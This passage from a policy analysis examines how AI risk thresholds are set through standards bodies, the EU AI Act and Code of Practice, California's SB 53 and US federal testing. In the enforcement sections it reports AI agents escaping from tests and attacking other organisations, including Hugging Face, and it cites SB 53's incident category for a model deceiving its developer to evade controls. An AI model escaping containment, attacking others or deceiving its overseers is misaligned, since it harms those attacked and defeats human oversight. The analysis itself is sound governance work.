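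SC 42 doesn't seem close to filling the gap. No project on ISO's list in June 2026 had frontier or general-purpose AI in its title. The closest were guidance on the risks of generative AI, which had reached the comment stage, and projects on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and incident reporting, which were at an earlier stage. Some of these may be useful for frontier models, but none of their titles suggests a threshold for dangerous capabilities. If a country proposed such a threshold now, the final vote might not come until 2030.

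### Who can afford to take part

SC 42 has become more international, but membership doesn't guarantee much influence. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that rich countries send far larger delegations and speak more, while members from poorer countries often abstain. Abstentions don't count, so the decision is left to the countries that have the resources to follow the work.

Civil society groups and small companies also struggle with the cost and time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that Big Tech pays specialists to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts can barely manage five. Large companies can also place experts in several national committees, which weakens the protection that one vote per country is supposed to provide.

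However, the companies with the most influence aren't necessarily the ones building frontier models. Interviewees said that OpenAI, among others, was largely absent from standards work. It has no tradition of taking part and little reason to start, because its models work without an international standard. Makers of network equipment need standards because their products have to connect to other companies' products.

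The interviews are useful because ISO and IEC publish little about who drafts a standard. But the interviewees gave their impressions, and Roberts and Ziosi chose people with varied views rather than a representative sample. The interviews also focused on fairness in language models, and civil society groups may mind being absent from that work more than from work on cyberattacks.

In its January 2025 study *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. Smith refers to hundreds of experts in JTC 21, so the count may not cover everyone who contributes. It also doesn't show who wrote which clause or how hard each person worked, and one full-time specialist may have more influence than ten people who rarely attend.

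Smith considers JTC 21 one of the most diverse European standards committees in memory. It can be that diverse and still have a corporate majority, because most standards committees are full of engineers from industry. The dispute is partly about whether to compare JTC 21 with other committees or with the public that its standards will affect. A European Ombudsman document shows that in the same month the Commission and a complainant's representatives discussed the range of experts in JTC 21 and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC.

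Easier attendance isn't a complete solution. Some interviewees complained that newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled, partly because they couldn't attend consistently. Long-term funding for a few experts from civil society and poorer countries might therefore achieve more than inviting many people to a single meeting. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants of this kind.

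### Does a country's own system give it an advantage?

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that technical merit and economic power don't fully explain whose preferences end up in international standards. A country also needs to learn early what an international body is planning and to present a clear position while the text can still change. This is easier when its domestic standards system fits the international one.

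ISO and IEC accept one member per country. In much of Europe, a single national body heads an organised system, gathers views from industry and passes them on. The United States has long had many competing standards organisations, which ANSI coordinates only loosely. Büthe and Mattli surveyed American and European companies and found that this difference put American firms at a disadvantage in ISO and IEC, despite the size of the American economy. In accounting, where the international body more closely resembled the American and British systems, continental European countries were at a disadvantage.

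AI fits this argument only partly. An American chairs SC 42 and ANSI runs its secretariat, so the US position there doesn't look weak. The rules require both to set aside national interests, but the chair still judges when there is consensus. Large American companies can also get around a weak national system by joining other countries' committees. Only European bodies vote in JTC 21, but a company from outside Europe may be able to take part through its European offices.

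Büthe and Mattli's argument about domestic systems works best where one international body dominates. Frontier AI companies can instead help write guidance in the Frontier Model Forum, work with CAISI or UK AISI, or publish their own frameworks. The advantage there goes to whoever has models, staff and computing power, regardless of their country's standards system. The argument may therefore help explain who shapes a management standard like 42001, but it is less useful for a test of hacking ability. If a law made SC 42's text the only accepted one, the argument would probably become much more relevant.

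### What companies and committees could learn from each other

Ziosi and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk-management standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and a medical-device standard. They looked for gaps in both the frameworks and the standards.

The frameworks dealt better with specific dangers. They named capabilities to watch for and tests to run, and some used early signs of danger to trigger deeper testing. Several provided for outside testers, which risk-management standards rarely mention. Meta tied its thresholds directly to a choice between stopping development, withholding a model and releasing it.

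The standards were better at making an organisation explain itself. Most of the frameworks didn't define risk or justify where their thresholds were set. They also didn't specify how to translate a test result into the likelihood and severity of harm, or how to combine results from several methods. This made it hard to tell whether a "high" rating for biology meant the same level of risk as a "high" rating for hacking. Koessler and colleagues had worried about the same inconsistency.

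The two approaches aren't always compatible. Risk-management standards usually start from a product's intended use, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer can't foresee them all. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that a company could start with its own internal uses, which it knows well, and learn about other uses through contracts and monitoring after release.

The comparison covered only what companies had published by 2025. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing reasoning may exist inside the companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their frameworks since. The main recommendation still looks sensible. If a standard required companies to connect each threshold to an estimate of harm, outsiders would have something specific to dispute, though a company could still choose a high level of risk and justify it well.

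### Three possible roles for government institutes

Formal committees are slow and know relatively little about frontier models, whereas the government institutes test those models regularly. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, proposed three ways for the institutes to help write standards, and rated each of them:

| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Examples of suitable work |
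|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes in the original Seoul Declaration group, including the US, UK, Japan and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared tests |
| The US and China, perhaps with that group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary, shared methods for studying how models work |

Fort uses "legitimacy" mainly to mean broad participation and acceptance, close to what Schmidt calls input legitimacy. The ratings are her own judgements, and some are now dated. She expected the first group to move quickly because its members were like-minded, but that looks less certain since the reported American request to keep new models from UK AISI. The institutes' network has still published guidance on tests, but agreeing on thresholds would be much harder.

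Roberts and Ziosi instead want SC 42 and similar committees to standardise management and well-established practice, and institutes and industry groups to write the detailed tests. Tests could then change every few months without another international vote, but most countries would have no say in the organisations that choose them.

Fort would have the small group set thresholds because countries with similar values and risk tolerance are more likely to agree on a number. That's probably true, but the harm from a frontier model would also reach other countries, and the group's expertise gives it no special right to decide how many deaths people in Brazil or India should tolerate.

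Fort suggests that the small group could later submit its standards to SC 42. This would combine early expertise with a wider vote. But if the group submitted a finished threshold, other countries could do little more than accept it, reject it or find technical faults in it. They could help choose the threshold if the group instead submitted its estimates of harm at several possible levels.

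## How European law gives expert documents legal force

ISO standards are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act gives legal weight to documents that experts write, in two ways. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can follow a harmonised standard from CEN and CENELEC. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice until there are standards for their models.

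| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the document | The Commission | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission |
| Who writes it | CEN-CENELEC's AI committee | Independent chairs appointed by the Commission |
| Who checks it | The Commission, before the Official Journal cites it | The Commission, after hearing the member states' AI Board |
| What following it achieves | A presumption of compliance | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
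| Position in late 2026 | Duties postponed, partly because standards are late | Code in use and enforcement under way |

### From a request to a presumption

Since 1985, EU legislators have usually confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and revised its request in 2025. The request covers duties on high-risk systems, including duties on data, human oversight and accuracy. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, although the AI Act allows standards for them.

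The European Commission described its role in the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and the original request. It can refuse to cite the standard but cannot rewrite the technical content.

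The Commission also considered ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for quality management, but decided that it was unsuitable because it and the Act are based on fundamentally different ideas of risk. ISO's risk standards mainly cover what might stop an organisation from meeting its objectives, whereas the Act covers harm to people's health, safety and rights, so a company can manage the first kind of risk very well while creating a lot of the second.

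If a company follows a cited standard, the presumption means that a regulator who thinks it has still broken the law has to make the case. *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits the presumption to the duties that the standard covers, so following a standard on accuracy creates no presumption that the company has met its duties on human oversight.

Companies may show compliance without following the standard, but this can be expensive. Some EU product laws let manufacturers skip an outside assessment if they follow the relevant standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can skip it only if they also apply AI standards, or an official substitute, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

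The Commission can write a substitute itself under Article 41, called a "common specification", which gives the same presumption. It can do this if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that don't match the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline by February 2026, but the Commission had no plans to use this power. It was considering guidance as a stopgap and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

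The European Parliament and the Council instead postponed some of the law's duties, giving the late standards as one of their reasons. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

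They rejected a proposal to tie these dates to the availability of standards, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties should therefore apply even if the committee is late again. The proposal would have given a private committee some control over when a public law took effect.

### Two rulings on who owns a standard

The first ruling arose from a dispute over a cracked building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt that swelled because it contained pyrite. The contract required the rock to meet an Irish standard based on a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice if that court could interpret the European standard, which a private body had written.

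In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it. The Court relied on the legal effects of the presumption of conformity and on the Commission's role in requesting and supervising the standard. But it held that the standard did not dictate how an Irish court should establish a breach of contract, so a standard can be part of EU law without being compulsory for every purpose.

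Standards bodies sell their standards, though people might expect to read them for free if they are part of the law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on the safety of toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because citizens need to be able to check what the law requires. It didn't decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

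Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that counted the members of the AI committee, wants to extend this reasoning to the drafting stage. In a complaint to the Ombudsman, it argued that the public should know who the drafters work for and be able to read the minutes. The Commission replied that the ruling applies only after a standard is cited, because an uncited draft has no legal effect. The Commission also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

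The Commission's reading fits the logic of the two rulings, but it gives the public access when the text is hardest to change. Even the Commission has no record of who employs the drafters. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about each other. The Commission instead cited a committee questionnaire in which more than half the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. Corporate Europe Observatory's count found a corporate majority, and outsiders can't easily tell which is more accurate without knowing the experts' affiliations. The inquiry was still open in May 2026, when the European Ombudsman, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), thanked the Commission for its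 cooperation so far.

### The objection to private rule-makers

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that most of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. The draft's requirements were broad, and a company would find it cheaper and safer to follow a standard than to interpret the requirements itself. Private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would therefore settle questions about those rights, and the European Parliament would have no veto over the standards.

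The usual reply is that legislation still sets the essential requirements. Elected representatives decide that a system must be accurate and open to human oversight, and engineers only work out how to achieve this. If the engineers get it wrong, the Commission can refuse to cite the standard. Parliament or a member state can also object after citation, although the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

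This division works well when the legal requirement already implies a fairly clear answer. If a law says that a crane must not collapse under its stated load, engineers still have plenty to decide, but hardly anyone disputes the aim. The AI Act's rules on risk management, by contrast, require that the remaining risk be "acceptable", without saying how much is acceptable or to whom. If a standard sets the level, a private committee is making that value choice; otherwise each company makes its own.

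The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards shows how hard this is to avoid. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee can hardly turn "acceptable" into a reproducible test without interpreting that word. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore seem right about requirements like this one, even though the Commission now supervises standards more closely than it did before *James Elliott*. Legislators could answer the objection by setting more of the levels themselves, but they would then have to defend those levels.

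### Where 10^25 came from

For general-purpose models, legislators set a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The figure emerged from negotiations in late 2023, and no published calculation seems to link it to any amount of harm. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was low enough to include the leading model of the time.

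A common approximation shows what the number means in practice:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. If the developer doubles the training data, the total rises to about 1.3 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The count also includes operations used for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training run.

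The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Parliament or the Council has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. The Digital Omnibus didn't alter the figure, which is still 10^25 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026.

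Any change has to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which is odd for a safety threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that can help someone plan a serious cyberattack may no longer count as highly capable once much better models exist, but it is just as useful to the attacker unless defences have improved. The definition helps a small regulator by identifying the leading developers, but it doesn't set a limit on acceptable danger. Carey (2025) makes a related criticism in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold than as a proxy for how little anyone knows about these models.

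A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer might show, for example, that an inefficient training run produced a model far weaker than the leaders. The Commission would then have to judge the developer's test results, so evaluations are still needed under the compute threshold, but the burden is on the developer.

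The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as its test results and number of users. This could cover a small, efficient model that falls below the compute threshold.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such a decision by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel can do so if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then designate the model, demand information or test it, but it doesn't have to. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair. No alert appears to have become public.

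### Nine months of drafting

In autumn 2024, the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice in four working groups. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their subjects as transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text was published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline, but it took far less time than most formal standards.

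The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts of the Code, and most participants could only comment on them. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an unsigned web page, overstates most participants' role by saying that over 1,000 stakeholders drafted the Code together. After the third draft, the chairs took comments through a survey, working groups and separate workshops for model providers, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The workshops gave companies an extra chance to explain what they thought was unworkable.

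Several drafters had already worked on thresholds. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs of other groups included Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, and Marta Ziosi, who helped compare company frameworks with formal standards. Their involvement may help explain why the final text combines the capability thresholds that companies already used with a duty to justify them.

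The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all three. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Digital Omnibus made the Code's legal status clearer and slightly weaker. Originally, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU. Now the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. Parliament and the Council also stated that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission doesn't have to assume that a signatory complies.

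### The provider writes the criteria

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) takes a developer through a process that resembles the companies' own safety frameworks:

1. The developer writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce risks, and gives the AI Office a copy.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
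3. It estimates each risk, using evaluations, threat scenarios and other evidence.
4. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and decides whether to go ahead.
5. It adds safeguards, protects the model from theft and repeats the assessment if necessary.
6. It sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, normally before release.
7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

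Signatories have most of their discretion in the fourth step. Under Commitment 4, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they set their own criteria for accepting risk. For each compulsory risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must explain how the tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risk isn't acceptable, they can't simply go ahead. But the Code doesn't specify where to set the tiers or how large the margin should be.

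The hypothetical model described earlier completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks. Suppose two developers both set their dangerous tier at 15 tasks. One leaves a safety margin of two tasks, so its limit is 13 and the model passes, while the other leaves a margin of four, so its limit is 11 and the model fails. Both have written measurable tiers with a safety margin, and each could give reasons for its choice.

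METR (2025) has published a template for such a framework, with placeholders for the company to fill in. The template draws mainly on the Code and partly on METR's comparison of existing company policies.

The AI Office doesn't approve a company's criteria in advance, but it can question them afterwards, test the model and require stronger safeguards. To argue that a threshold is too loose, it would have to explain what level would be acceptable, and neither the Act nor the Code specifies a figure. Its first serious dispute over a company's criteria could set a level for the whole industry.

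This is still considerably better than a voluntary framework, because the AI Office can see reasoning that companies withhold from the public and can punish misleading answers. It could, for example, ask for documents showing when OpenAI's staff first had enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical, if the Act covers that stage of development.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

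Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, following the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bengio, who helped write the Code, sits on the panel and so now advises the body that enforces it. He probably understands the text better than almost anyone, but he may find it harder to see its faults.

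On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A regulator that depends on developers' reports can't easily find out about incidents the developers have missed.

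Virkkunen also described using outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but one of its recitals allows the testing to be internal or external. The Code has a firmer requirement for outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. If the Commission reads the Act as requiring what the Code requires, the voluntary Code could in practice set the minimum even for companies that refused to sign it.

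Bloomberg's sources say the Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would first have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts think this exemption puts the incidents outside the law. A Commission official thinks the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it's unclear whether it could enforce a threshold on a dangerous model that a company keeps for internal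 use and that hasn't escaped.

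## How the United States sets thresholds

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. California has a frontier AI law that New York and Illinois have used as a model. At the federal level, CAISI tests models that companies voluntarily submit, and an executive order has put the NSA in charge of a secret threshold for hacking ability. When the government blocked two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used its power over exports rather than any of these measures.

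### California's numbers

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

By the approximation used earlier for the EU's threshold, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total passes the threshold and the law applies. But if the developer's revenue was $400 million, most of the duties don't apply, however dangerous the model is. The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork,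 but it could also exempt a start-up with rich investors and few customers from those duties.

The threshold of 10^26 training operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it until the Commerce Department set a different one. No public calculation seems to link the number to any level of danger. It was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, so it probably excluded every model then on the market. California's legislators used the same number in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order.

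Biden's order also had a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California didn't copy it, so a small model trained on virus genomes falls outside SB 53.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

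The two limits are similar in size by one common measure of the value of a life. American transport officials value preventing a death at a little over $13 million, so preventing 50 deaths is worth nearly $700 million. But the figures changed from bill to bill, which suggests that legislators bargained over them. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage, and New York's legislators at first chose 100 people.

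Researchers have started to use these thresholds. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, because some frontier AI laws use those numbers. A later legislator could easily mistake this definition for independent support for the thresholds.

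California's definition also specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely, and a risk threshold needs both. In the invented example of an attack that kills 10,000 people, a model that raised attackers' chance of success by half would add 10 expected deaths a year. The harm is far above 50 deaths, but the attack would still happen only about once every 330 years, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the added risk is "material". A model that helped 100 separate attackers kill one person each wouldn't meet the definition, because each incident would be too small.

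California's SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to companies. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets and assesses its thresholds, and then follow it. It can change the framework, and even loosen the thresholds, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is much better than embarrassment alone, but it is small for a company with $50 billion in revenue, which the EU could fine around $1.5 billion.

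By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions. The department isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the annual review will cover who the law applies to, but not necessarily how much harm counts as catastrophic.

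### Checking the companies' work

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way of gathering evidence so that legislators can write better rules later. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning, while public bodies check their claims.

A year after the law passed, California still had basic choices to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want the state to build up its evaluation capacity and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

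Incident reports could be the hardest of these. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or actual catastrophic harm, while the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would count only under the fourth, if at all. The law could therefore leave out quite a few of the near misses it is meant to collect evidence about.

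The people who know this law best also move between the institutions involved. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state report that first set out the approach, has joined Anthropic.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The remaining differences are mostly in enforcement. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. A new office within New York's financial regulator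 will oversee the companies, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach as California's law.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have proposed its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, and certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits. Competition between certifiers might have produced better tests, but a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. It would not have set the level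 of risk they should accept.

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed going further, with mandatory safety standards and licensed verification organisations, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These organisations would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings. Officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The company could then go to court. The legislature would have to approve the proposal, and the state can't currently order such a shutdown.

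### CAISI's tests and its lack of power

When the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from CAISI's name in June 2025, it also told the agency to focus on demonstrable risks and be the industry's main government contact for testing. The agency was renamed again after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports.

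CAISI's work seems to have changed less than its name. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that it still tests and studies frontier models as it did under Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a group called TRAINS carries out the evaluations. CAISI leads the group, which includes staff from several departments, among them Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The government didn't disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do if a model performed badly. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements.

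CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May, a respectable total for an agency with about $15 million this year, roughly a sixth of UK AISI's budget. But outsiders can't tell whether any of them changed a company's plans. According to Transformer, the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because it might have reported its findings privately.

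Transformer and Hickok both report that CAISI stopped publishing assessments in June, but no official order to stop appears to be public. The claim that staff now report informally to a White House office is even less certain, because it comes from two unnamed former officials.

Congress has considered making CAISI's position more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its present role into law and authorise up to $20 million. The Great American AI Act, a draft that legislators haven't introduced, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. As Transformer describes them, neither would let CAISI itself set a binding threshold or stop a release.

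### The classified threshold

In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering an order that would require approval for AI models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, rules out such a requirement.

It assigns the cyber benchmark to the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA. They must consult several White House officials and NIST, which houses CAISI. They must also decide the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, or until 1 August by the Congressional Research Service's calculation in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

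A later clause in the White House text lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model meets the designation, but doesn't name the official who answers. This leaves unclear whether the Director of the NSA sets the threshold, applies it to individual models, or both. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST isn't on this list, so the government's main civilian testers have a formal say in building the benchmark but not in the Director's decision.

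A developer that volunteers a covered model for the 30 days of government access can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it next. Early access could help if it lets banks and hospitals fix weaknesses before criminals can use the model. But the order doesn't require any safeguard or delay when a model scores high, so a company could learn that its model is exceptionally good at hacking and still release it on schedule.

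The order's ban on mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits applies only to its section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls to block a model. The order also gives companies no enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't sue under it if officials wrongly designated a model.

Keeping the benchmark secret hides which attacks the government can detect, a security reason that Hickok acknowledges. Published tasks might also end up in training data, which OpenAI suspected had happened when Astra got a perfect score. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early testing gives the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The article also argues that the secrecy hides little, because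 nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

If that last point is right, publishing the method would do little harm, and outsiders might improve it. The government could also publish the threshold and keep the tasks secret. For example, it could announce that the threshold covers any model that can complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert a week. An adversary would learn very little from that, and the public could at least debate whether the threshold was too high.

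Hickok also points out that for drugs, cars and environmental permits, the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. But under the order, even some of the people who build a model might not learn its score if they lack security clearance. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the officials decide what is appropriate. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust a certificate from an American intelligence agency.

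In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu is more concerned about errors, because she reads the order as letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cyber expertise, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials with clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, since a company with early access to the strongest models could gain a large advantage over its rivals.

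This would probably improve the tests, and the centres' existing contracts would make it fairly quick to arrange, but the public still wouldn't know the threshold. The assessors also wouldn't be fully independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays these centres. A centre would find it easier to point out a broken test than to argue that its main customer had tolerated too much risk.

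### Whether a test stopped Fable 5

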